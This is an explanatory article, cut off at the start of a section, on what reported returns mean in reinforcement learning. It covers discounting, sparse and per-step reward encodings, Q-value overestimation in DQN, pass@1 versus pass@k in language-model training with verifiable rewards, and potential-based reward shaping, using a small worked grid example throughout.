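# Interpreting returns in reinforcement learning with sparse, engineered and relabelled rewards

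## Reward, return and the measures of an agent's performance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and after each step the agent receives a number called the reward. The sum of the rewards over one attempt at a task is the return, and training aims to maximize the average return. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach programs to play video games and control robot arms, and they commonly report the result as a return.

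An agent's return is harder to interpret than a test score because the same behaviour can earn different returns depending on how rewards are assigned. A designer can give a reward only for success, add smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning, or have the algorithm recompute rewards afterwards. What, then, can we conclude about an agent from its reported return?

### States, actions and episodes

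A state is a description of the agent's situation, and an action is a move it can make there. Most theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as the absence of memory, meaning that the state must already contain whatever matters about the past. The designer therefore has to decide what to include in the state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image alone. A single image does not show the whole situation, so they gave the network the last four frames.

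A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each available action. An episode is one attempt at the task. It begins in a starting state and ends when the agent reaches a terminal state or a time limit, after which the environment resets.

A small map has a start S and a goal G, and the agent has two actions at S. The risky action leads with probability 0.5 to a state M, one step from G, and otherwise to a pit, where the agent is stuck until the time limit. The safe action is the first step of a six-step route that always reaches G. If the time limit is at least six steps, an agent that always takes the safe action has a success rate of 100%. Always taking the risky action lowers the success rate to 50%, but the successful episodes take only two steps. An agent that takes the risky action with probability p has a success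 rate of 1 − p/2.

That description does not include a reward. The map, the policy and the time limit are enough to determine the success rates, but the returns also depend on the reward the designer chooses, and that choice can give either route the higher return.

### Return and value

Write rₜ for the reward that follows the action at step t. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from step t onwards as

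Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. The reward for the current action counts in full, so a reward that arrives on the nth step of an episode has the weight γⁿ⁻¹ in the return from the start.

Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used γ = 0.98 for a simulated robot arm; at that setting, a reward of −1 on every step forever adds up to −50. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and about 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. γ = 0.95 then corresponds to an average length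 of about 20 steps, or two seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. For tasks of known, fixed length, a designer can set γ = 1 and add up the rewards. Different discount factors generally give different returns for identical behaviour.

The return also depends on chance. On the map above, one episode of gambling yields either the return of a quick arrival or the return of the pit, never the average of the two. Training is meant to raise the expected return, which is the average over all such chance outcomes.

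The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. Q-functions are convenient for control because an agent that knows the Q-value of each action can pick the action with the highest one. A policy that always does this is called "greedy".

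Returns have a useful recursive form. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, or Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Averaging over chance turns this into the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy it reads

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E stands for the average over the states and rewards that may follow. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state where it leads. For the risky action at S this becomes

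Q∗(S, risky) = E[r] + γ(½V∗(M) + ½V∗(pit))

with V∗ for the value of a state under the best policy. The pit enters with the same weight as M. A procedure that leaves out the pit, or counts it too seldom, will overvalue the gamble.

The Q-learning algorithm uses the Bellman equation to improve a table of estimates. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). This target depends partly on the algorithm's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, called the deep Q-network (DQN).

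### Learning from stored experience

DQN saves each transition, the record (s, a, r, s′) of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from that buffer. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent one million frames. They gave three reasons for using replay: each transition can be used in many updates, random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps, and mixing old and new behaviour keeps the training data from shifting abruptly each time the policy changes. Because the buffer contains transitions from many earlier policies, the algorithm must be capable of off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from experience gathered under another. On-policy learning evaluates the policy the agent is currently following. Q-learning can learn off-policy because an old transition is still good evidence of where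 an action led, and the target uses the best next action by current estimates, whatever the agent did next.

The algorithm also doesn't need the probability of falling into the pit as an input. If the agent has gambled often, the buffer holds about as many transitions from S to the pit as from S to M, and training on both moves the estimate towards the average of the two outcomes. The reward is one entry in each stored transition, and an algorithm can overwrite it later, as hindsight relabelling does when it changes the goal.

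### Four numbers called "performance"

The task reward specifies what the designer wants done. The training reward is what the learning algorithm receives, after any additions or alterations. Each has its own return, and papers also report two other quantities as measures of performance.

| Number | Who computes it | From what |
|---|---|---|
| Training return | The training program | Training rewards, summed over an episode |
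| Task return | Whoever evaluates the agent | Task rewards, summed over an episode |
| Success rate | Whoever evaluates the agent | A yes-or-no success condition, checked in each test episode |
| Predicted value | The agent's own network | A state and the available actions, before the outcome is known |

The Atari work shows that the training return and the task return can differ widely even when nobody intends to change the task. Game scores vary greatly in scale, so Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, which let them use one learning rate for all the games. They then evaluated the agents on the unmodified games. With clipping, a target worth 200 points gives the same reward as one worth 10, so the training return counts scoring events rather than the points that make up the task return. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that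 this could hurt the agent's play. Their published scores are also undiscounted sums of rewards, although the algorithm learned to maximise a discounted sum.

Even a task return depends on which episodes the evaluator includes. DQN averaged 581 points on Space Invaders, with the agent taking a random action 5% of the time, and scored 1,075 in its best single episode. The share of random actions is usually higher during training because the agent has to explore. In the same experiments, it fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and stayed there. Some researchers therefore pause learning at intervals to run separate evaluation episodes. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, includes a comparison, averaged over five runs, in which training and evaluation scores hardly differed at the default exploration settings. Running separate evaluation episodes doesn't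 change which reward is added up, so a clipped or supplemented return measured this way is still not a task return.

Measuring success rate does not require choosing a reward, and Andrychowicz and colleagues give binary success as an example of "the metric we truly care about", but success still has to be defined. In their task of pushing a box to a target, an episode succeeds if the box is within 7 cm of the target at the end; for a sliding puck the tolerance is 20 cm. For a toy problem in which the agent flips bits to match a target string, the same paper counts success at any moment of the episode. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a model that interprets video, also counts success at any moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough. Under that rule, a box that reaches its target and then slides off would count as a success, even though it would fail if judged at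 the end of the episode.

The *SOLE-R1* protocol otherwise clearly separates the performance measure from the training signal. The evaluators judge success from the true state of the environment, which neither the policy nor the reward model can access during training. They also switch off exploration noise and run each episode for a fixed number of steps. A success rate records only whether the agent succeeds, so an agent that reaches G on the sixth step and one that wanders and arrives just before the time limit both score 100%.

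The predicted value is the agent's own estimate of its future return. Mnih and colleagues collected a fixed set of states before training began and tracked the average of the network's highest Q-value in each. This average rose smoothly, while the average game score fluctuated, since a small change in the network's weights can greatly change which states the agent visits. The smoother curve is not necessarily the better measure of progress, because the predicted value can be wrong, and even a perfect prediction would give the discounted training return rather than the game score.

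The forecasts are also biased upwards because the Bellman target takes the maximum over several estimates, and the largest estimate tends to be one with a positive error. Suppose all actions in a state have the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With m actions, the maximum then exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.6 for four actions and about 0.89 for eighteen, the sizes of the smallest and largest action sets in the seven Atari games. Bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states.

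van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, checked this on six Atari games. They compared the network's average predictions with the discounted returns that the trained agent then actually obtained. DQN's predictions ended well above the returns, in some games vastly so, and the agent's scores fell at about the point in training where the overestimates set in. Anyone watching only the predicted values would have seen improvement while the agent was getting worse. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best next action and an older copy of it to judge that action's value, which brought predictions much closer to returns.

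In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured the gap between predicted and true returns on 57 Atari games and found that Double DQN still overestimates on all of them except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method trains two value estimates, each used to evaluate the actions selected by the other. It reduced overestimation on 42 of the games and outscored Double DQN on 47, with an aggregate score 31% higher. When they put the two estimates in completely separate networks, the predictions dropped further, often below the true returns, but the advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Less overestimation did not reliably mean better play, so neither the prediction nor its gap from the true return can substitute for the task return.

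## What return means when reward is sparse

A sparse reward has the same value on almost every step and changes only on success. It stays close to the task because the designer doesn't have to guess which intermediate steps are useful. However, a designer can still express "reach the goal" as a number in several ways, and the resulting returns measure different things.

### Three encodings of the same goal

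The simplest encoding gives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 on every other step, without discounting. Every episode then has a return of 1 or 0, so the expected return equals the probability of success. On the map with the pit, the expected return is 0.5 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one.

With discounting, an arrival on step n is worth γⁿ⁻¹, so the return depends on both success and speed. At γ = 0.9, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the safe action 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, which reduces the safe action's lead from 0.5 to 0.14. The two are equal when 0.5γ = γ⁵, or γ⁴ = 0.5, which gives γ ≈ 0.84. Below that value the risky action has the higher return. If 1 − γ is read as the chance of interruption at each step, then at γ ≈ 0.84 the agent has an even chance of completing the safe route's four extra steps uninterrupted, the same as its chance of missing the pit on the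 risky route.

The third encoding gives −1 per step until arrival and 0 on the arriving step. Without discounting, an episode that reaches G on step n has a return of −(n − 1), and one that never arrives has a return of −T, where T is the time limit. The safe action has a return of −5. The risky action has a return of −1 or −T with equal probability, so its expected return is −(1 + T)/2. The two actions are equal at T = 9, and the risky action has the higher expected return only when T is smaller.

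| Reward | Risky | Safe | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.59 | Safe |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Risky |
| −1 per step, T = 50 | −25.5 | −5 | Safe |
| −1 per step, T = 8 | −4.5 | −5 | Risky |
| −1 per step, pit ends the episode | −1 | −5 | Risky |

The success rates are the same in every row.

A per-step penalty also makes an average return ambiguous. With T = 50, a mean of −25.5 could come from an agent that succeeds in two steps in half its episodes and fails in the rest, or from one that always succeeds but takes 26.5 steps on average. A separate success rate is needed to distinguish them.

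*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) uses a variant of this encoding for a suite of simulated robot tasks. The reward is 0 on any step when the object is at its target (within 5 cm for the robot arm) and −1 otherwise, and every episode in the arm experiments runs for 50 steps. The return is therefore minus the number of steps spent off target, but Plappert and colleagues reported success rates instead.

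### Time limits and endings

Under the per-step penalty, the time limit determines how negative the return of a failed episode is. Engineers may choose the limit for unrelated reasons, such as saving computing time, but raising it from 8 to 50 steps on the map reverses which action has the higher return. With an undiscounted reward of 1 on arrival, any limit of at least six steps gives the same returns.

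The choice between rewarding the final outcome and penalising each step matters when researchers average returns over tasks with different step limits. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household chores, with a limit of 50 steps, and on online shopping, with a limit of 15, and rewarded the final outcome. If the reward had been −1 per step, an agent that failed by reaching the limit would have had an undiscounted return of −50 on a chore and −15 on a purchase.

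The return also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose that falling into the pit ends the episode. The agent then receives −1 for the first step and nothing more, as it does when it reaches G by way of M, so falling in doesn't lower its return. Even an action that always led straight into the pit would have a return of −1, which is better than the safe route's −5. An agent trained on this reward could learn to jump in, and its return would improve as it did so. In this example, an extra penalty for falling in fixes the problem only if it is more than 8. The arrival reward doesn't have this flaw, since the pit is worth 0 whether or not the episode continues.

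The two encodings do rank all policies identically when returns are discounted and there is no time limit. The per-step penalties before an arrival on step n then add up to −(1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ), which is the discounted arrival return minus 1, divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the penalty version gives −5.5 for the risky action and about −4.1 for the safe one, the same order as their arrival returns of 0.45 and 0.59.

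### Why sparse reward is hard to learn from

A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing outcomes, but before the first success all outcomes are the same. When OpenAI announced the robot tasks, it gave the example of an arm that must hit a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach. The first attempts will almost certainly miss, and each will yield a constant reward of −1, which contains no learning signal.

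The wait for a first success can be very long. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it chooses the right one of four actions six times in a row. Random behaviour then succeeds in about one in 4,096 episodes, and with ten such choices, in about one in a million. In a continuous space, where the goal may be an exact position, random behaviour may never succeed.

Learning remains noisy after the first success. At a success rate of 1%, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 return is about ten times its mean, and a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no success. A single reward at the end of an episode also doesn't show which actions mattered. Chakrabarti and Indurthi point out that a late error can reduce the credit given to useful earlier steps.

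The return curve is also a poor guide to progress during this period. An agent that stops the puck just short of the target gets the same minimum return as one that never touches it, so the curve can be flat whether the agent is improving steadily or not at all.

Plappert and colleagues compared the sparse reward with a dense one based on distance to the target. Plain DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, typically learned more easily with the dense reward, and on the robot-hand tasks it often learned nothing. When they added hindsight relabelling, which treats failures as successes at other goals, the sparse reward worked better. They suggest that it is easier for a value network to separate success from failure than to fit a complicated function of distances and rotations. They also suspect that the dense reward pushes the agent towards one strategy, such as turning an object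 directly when it would be better to grasp it first. If they are right, the main difficulty with sparse reward is getting any successes to learn from.

An agent with a 50% success rate on the map could have any of three problems. It may never have followed the safe route to its end, so it has no evidence that the route works and needs to explore more. It may have followed the route but still misjudge its value, in which case it needs better learning. Or it may have learned the values of the safe route and the gamble correctly under γ = 0.8, in which case the gamble does maximise its return and the reward or discount factor needs to change. The training log shows whether the agent ever succeeded by the safe route, which helps distinguish the first problem from the other two.

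Another test is to make success easier to reach and see whether the agent then learns. For a task of lifting a box to a target, Andrychowicz and colleagues started some training episodes with the box already in the gripper. Plappert and colleagues found this unnecessary when some targets were on the table instead of in the air.

### Language models and pass/fail checkers

Developers train language models on the same kind of reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program then checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Without discounting, this is the same as the first encoding, so the expected return is the pass rate, which is the chance that a single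 answer passes, averaged over the training problems.

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers passes, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so training makes the passing answer more likely. If all eight fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no signal.

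Groups of answers are often uniform, meaning that all of them pass or all of them fail. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that a problem with pass probability p produces a uniform group of G answers with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight answers, this is under 1% at p = 0.5, but 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. In one experiment in *P^2O* (2026), the model failed all six attempts at 28.2% of the hard training problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that training checkpoints with a larger share of all-fail problems tended to perform worse. This is only a correlation, and a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

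*DAPO* (2025) proposes sampling extra problems and dropping those whose answers all pass or all fail. This avoids wasted updates, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it steers training towards problems of medium difficulty, since hard problems are the most likely to be dropped. The filter also changes what the average training reward means. With eight answers per problem, a problem with a 1% pass rate enters the batch only when at least one answer passes, so its average reward in the batch is about 13%. Reading the filtered average as a pass rate therefore overestimates the model on hard problems and underestimates it on easy ones.

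*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a graph-search task to study what happens when a model never produces a correct answer. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diverse answers and finer assignment of credit all failed to get training started. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm.

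Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, had more success with partial credit. They used programming puzzles in a syntax invented for the study, so that the model could not have seen solutions. The starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with GRPO on a pass/fail reward made no progress. They then rewarded the fraction of test cases that each program passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. When they switched back to pass/fail from that point, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, which would have been good reason to stop the run, and then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

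Partial credit can also mislead as a measure of performance. Chakrabarti and Indurthi used a shopping benchmark that has both a graded score and a success rate, which is the percentage of requests fully satisfied. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompted to reason between actions, has a graded score of 40.1, compared with 31.8 for the much larger GPT-4o. But its success rate is only 11.3%, compared with 23.7% for GPT-4o.

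### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the pass rate for single attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a single problem with pass rate p. On the map, an agent that always gambles has a 99.9% chance of reaching G at least once in ten episodes, so pass@10 hardly distinguishes it from an agent that always plays safe. Pass@k is a sensible measure of usefulness when it is easy to make many attempts and a checker can pick out a good one, but not when a single fall into the pit is enough to do the damage.

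Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders when averaged over several problems. Suppose model A solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while model B solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Pass@1 is 10% for A and 45% for B, but pass@64 is 99.9% for A and 50% for B. Training on a pass/fail reward optimizes pass@1 and changes pass@k only as a side effect.

### Does the training add abilities?

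This by-product is central to a dispute about whether RLVR teaches language models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

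In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked which individual questions models could solve before and after RLVR training, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. After long training, one model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve 48 new questions but could no longer solve 175 others. Losses were much smaller in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, though they still exceeded the gains. Training still made success much more reliable on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, a model closely related to the 1.5-billion-parameter one succeeded 96% of the time on the first attempt, against 12% for the model it started from, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% on the first attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but 30% against 40% with 1,024 attempts. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes the same pattern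 in a practitioner's run, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) requires the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer, and finds that RLVR then helps at every k. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, though. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems before training and 23 of 25 after. The reversal also appears in code, where a guess will rarely pass every test.

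On the other side, Sun and colleagues raised a model's success rate on their puzzles from 0% at 128 attempts to 100%. A sceptic can reply that failing 128 times doesn't show the original model could never succeed. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem per attempt would solve it within 128 attempts only about 1.3% of the time. This seems mostly a dispute about words, since a success that rare is of little use.

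Controlled experiments suggest that whether RLVR extends what a model can solve, or only makes it more reliable, depends on the training problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems in that range. It raised pass@128 by up to 42% on longer problems, but only when the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do.

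The model also seems to need some of the skill before reinforcement learning can improve it. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that after seeing examples of two-part problems, models learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that could solve the individual parts but had seen no combined examples did not improve. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which models did learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning.

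Using tools may widen the range further, because a search result gives the model information it didn't have. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds. With 64 attempts, the original agent solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained agent solved 81, gaining five and losing one. This is thin evidence, because the trained agent also gained three and lost three on mathematics problems, which were left out of training, so changes of this size can occur without any real expansion.

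The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Cursor trained a coding model at a much larger scale. Average performance and the best result from several attempts both rose throughout training, with no trade-off between them.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest that the results conflict because models learn to solve hard problems and forget easy ones at the same time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured pass@128. Training on the full set lowered it from 53.9% to 48.8% on Minerva and from 68.8% to 67.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Training only on hard problems gave 53.0% and 69.9%. When they extended the hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 averaged over the whole test set fell, but it rose steadily on the problems that the original model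 had never solved.

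## Shaping rewards that preserve the ranking of policies

A designer who finds a sparse reward too slow can add rewards for progress, for example a small amount for each step towards the goal. Researchers call this reward shaping. The danger is that the additions can change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one for states closer to success. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives

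F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Ng and colleagues proved that the optimal policies stay the same whatever function the designer picks. A poor potential can slow learning down, but a policy that is best with the shaping is also best without it.

### Why the additions cancel

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

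[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears as +γΦ(s₁) in the first term and as −γΦ(s₁) in the second, so it drops out. The same happens to every state between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it leaves

shaped return = task return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the starting state doesn't depend on what the agent does. In an episode that never ends, the last term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking, not just the best policy, and the size of every gap in expected return. When episodes begin in various states, the shift is the average of −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all policies with the same distribution of starting states.

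The term "potential" comes from physics, where the potential energy a hiker gains between two points depends on the heights of those points and not on the path taken. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops this analogy into a formal theory in which the shaping reward is a discounted version of a gradient.

On the map with the pit, suppose γ = 0.9 and arriving at G earns 1. The pit and G both end the episode and have a potential of zero. For every other state, Φ is −1/6 times the number of steps left to G, counted along the safe route from S. Then Φ(S) = −1, the next state on the safe route has a potential of −5/6, and M, one step from G, has a potential of −1/6.

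| Path | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.25, 0.23, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 | 1 |
| Risky action, through M to G | 0.85, 0.17 | 1 |
| Risky action, into the pit | 1 | 1 |

All three paths collect the same total, but at very different rates. The expected return rises from 0.45 to 1.45 for the risky action and from 0.59 to 1.59 for the safe action.

### Gaps survive and ratios do not

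The safe action is still ahead by 0.14, but its percentage advantage has fallen from 31% under the task reward to 10% under the shaped one. With Φ(S) = −9 the advantage would be about 1.5%, and with Φ(S) = 0.45 the risky action would have a return of zero, so the percentage would be undefined. A percentage gain in shaped return therefore means nothing on its own. If the potential is known, adding the average Φ(s₀) back to the shaped return gives the discounted task return.

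For the same reason, researchers cannot use the training return to choose between potentials, because a lower Φ(S) raises the shaped return of any given behaviour. A researcher who keeps the potential with the highest training return will tend to pick the one that is lowest at the start, whether or not it helped the agent. Comparing the resulting agents on the task reward avoids this.

Shaping also changes predicted values, because the value of a state becomes its task value minus its potential. Suppose the designer knew V∗, the value of each state under the best policy, and used it as the potential. On the map, Φ(S) would be 0.59, the safe action would have a shaped return of 0 and the risky one −0.14. A perfect agent's average training return would then be zero, and a network that predicted zero for every state would be correct.

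### Is it the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to keep the optimal policy.

A bonus that is not potential-based can change the ranking of policies. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for choosing the risky action. This is not potential-based, because it raises the return of one action and leaves the other unchanged. On the map at γ = 0.9 it does no harm, since it raises the risky action's value only from 0.45 to 0.55, still below the other action's 0.59. But if the agent fell into the pit 40% of the time instead of 50%, the risky action would be worth 0.54 without the bonus and 0.64 with it, so the bonus would reverse the order. A designer can use such a bonus safely only if they know the odds of falling into the pit.

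Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse holds even when the designer knows more than the original proof allowed. The designer may know that certain transitions are impossible, such as moving through a wall, and potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, provided that wherever a state has several possible successors, different actions could lead to them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, treats the task as fixed and characterises all the changes to its reward that preserve the optimal policies. That set is larger, but using it requires knowledge that the designer of a learning agent usually lacks.

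### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping a Q-learning agent's rewards with a potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the agent's initial Q-value estimates.

The proof compares two learners. The first starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Both see the same transition from s to s′ with task reward r. The first learner's error, the gap between its target and its current estimate, is

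r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The second learner has no shaping reward, but its estimates for s and s′ already contain Φ(s) and Φ(s′), so its error works out to the same expression as the first learner's. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount. Their estimates still differ by Φ(s), so the argument applies again to the next transition. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. The two learners behave identically under any action-selection rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, including the greedy policy and the usual ways of mixing in random actions.

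This explains why a bad potential does no lasting harm to a learner that keeps a table of estimates, but can greatly slow its learning. Q-learning reaches the correct values from any starting point, given enough experience of every action and a suitable learning rate. However, Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when initial values are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic values keep the growth polynomial in a deterministic environment.

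The map shows how a first guess at the values can mislead the agent. Suppose the estimates start at zero and the agent tries each action at S once. When it tries the risky action, it falls into the pit and earns a shaping reward of 1. The first step of the safe route earns 0.25. The agent now rates the risky action above the safe one, even though the risky action failed. The equivalent learner without shaping starts with a value of −1 for S and 0 for the pit, so falling into the pit looks like an improvement. The agent ranks the two actions correctly only after further attempts have carried the value of reaching G back along the safe route to S.

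### How episodes end

Everything above assumes that the potential is zero in the last state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping can otherwise change which policy is best. In his example, an agent chooses between two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent earns 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it does better in the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

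On the map, far smaller values are enough to change the ranking. If the designer had left a potential of 0.32 on the pit, perhaps because the pit lies close to G in a straight line, the risky action would have ranked above the safe one. A negative potential on the pit would instead have lowered the risky action's return. That is a penalty and changes the task in the same way, even though it might look like a sensible precaution.

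Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. This fails because the designer may have placed the same misleading potentials one step earlier. The rule that works is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. Episodes that pass through that state and continue can use its normal potential.

When a time limit cuts an episode off, Grześ treats the cut-off like any other ending and sets the potential there to zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the normal potential. Its episodes last up to 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so the leftover term has a weight of only 0.04. On the map with γ = 0.9 and a limit of eight steps, the weight would be 0.43. An agent still in a state with a potential of −1 when time ran out would lose 0.43, three times the gap between the two routes.

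If the time limit is part of the task, nothing follows the last step, so the potential there must be zero. If the limit only saves computing time, the potential should keep its normal value, and the learning algorithm should treat the episode as unfinished and add its estimate of the last state's value. That estimate is a shaped value, so it already has Φ(s_T) subtracted from it, which cancels the leftover term in the shaped return.

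### Potentials that change during training

Designers often don't know a good potential before training and want to improve it as they go. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe the standard extension, due to Devlin and Kudenko, which gives each state the potential in use when the agent arrived there. The shaping reward is then γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). The discounted sum still telescopes, because each intermediate potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next with the same time index.

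*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a potential of this kind for simulated robot tasks. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a network trained on these choices supplies the potential. The model's errors could teach the robot the wrong task if its choices were used directly as the reward, but they should only slow learning when the choices are used as a potential. The potential is zero in terminal states and stays below 0.9 elsewhere, so the last step to the goal, which earns 1, is always worth taking.

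Müller and Kudenko's algorithm is off-policy and stores past transitions. When the potential changes, the stored shaping rewards still come from the old potential, while the learner's value estimates adjust to the new one, so the two no longer cancel. Müller and Kudenko therefore recompute all the stored shaping rewards after each change. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews such methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and calls it an open question how fast a potential can change before it destabilises the learner.

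A changing potential also makes the training curve misleading. The −Φ(s₀) term in the shaped return now changes during training. If the network's output for the starting state falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the training return rises by 0.4 even if the agent behaves as before.

### Advice about actions

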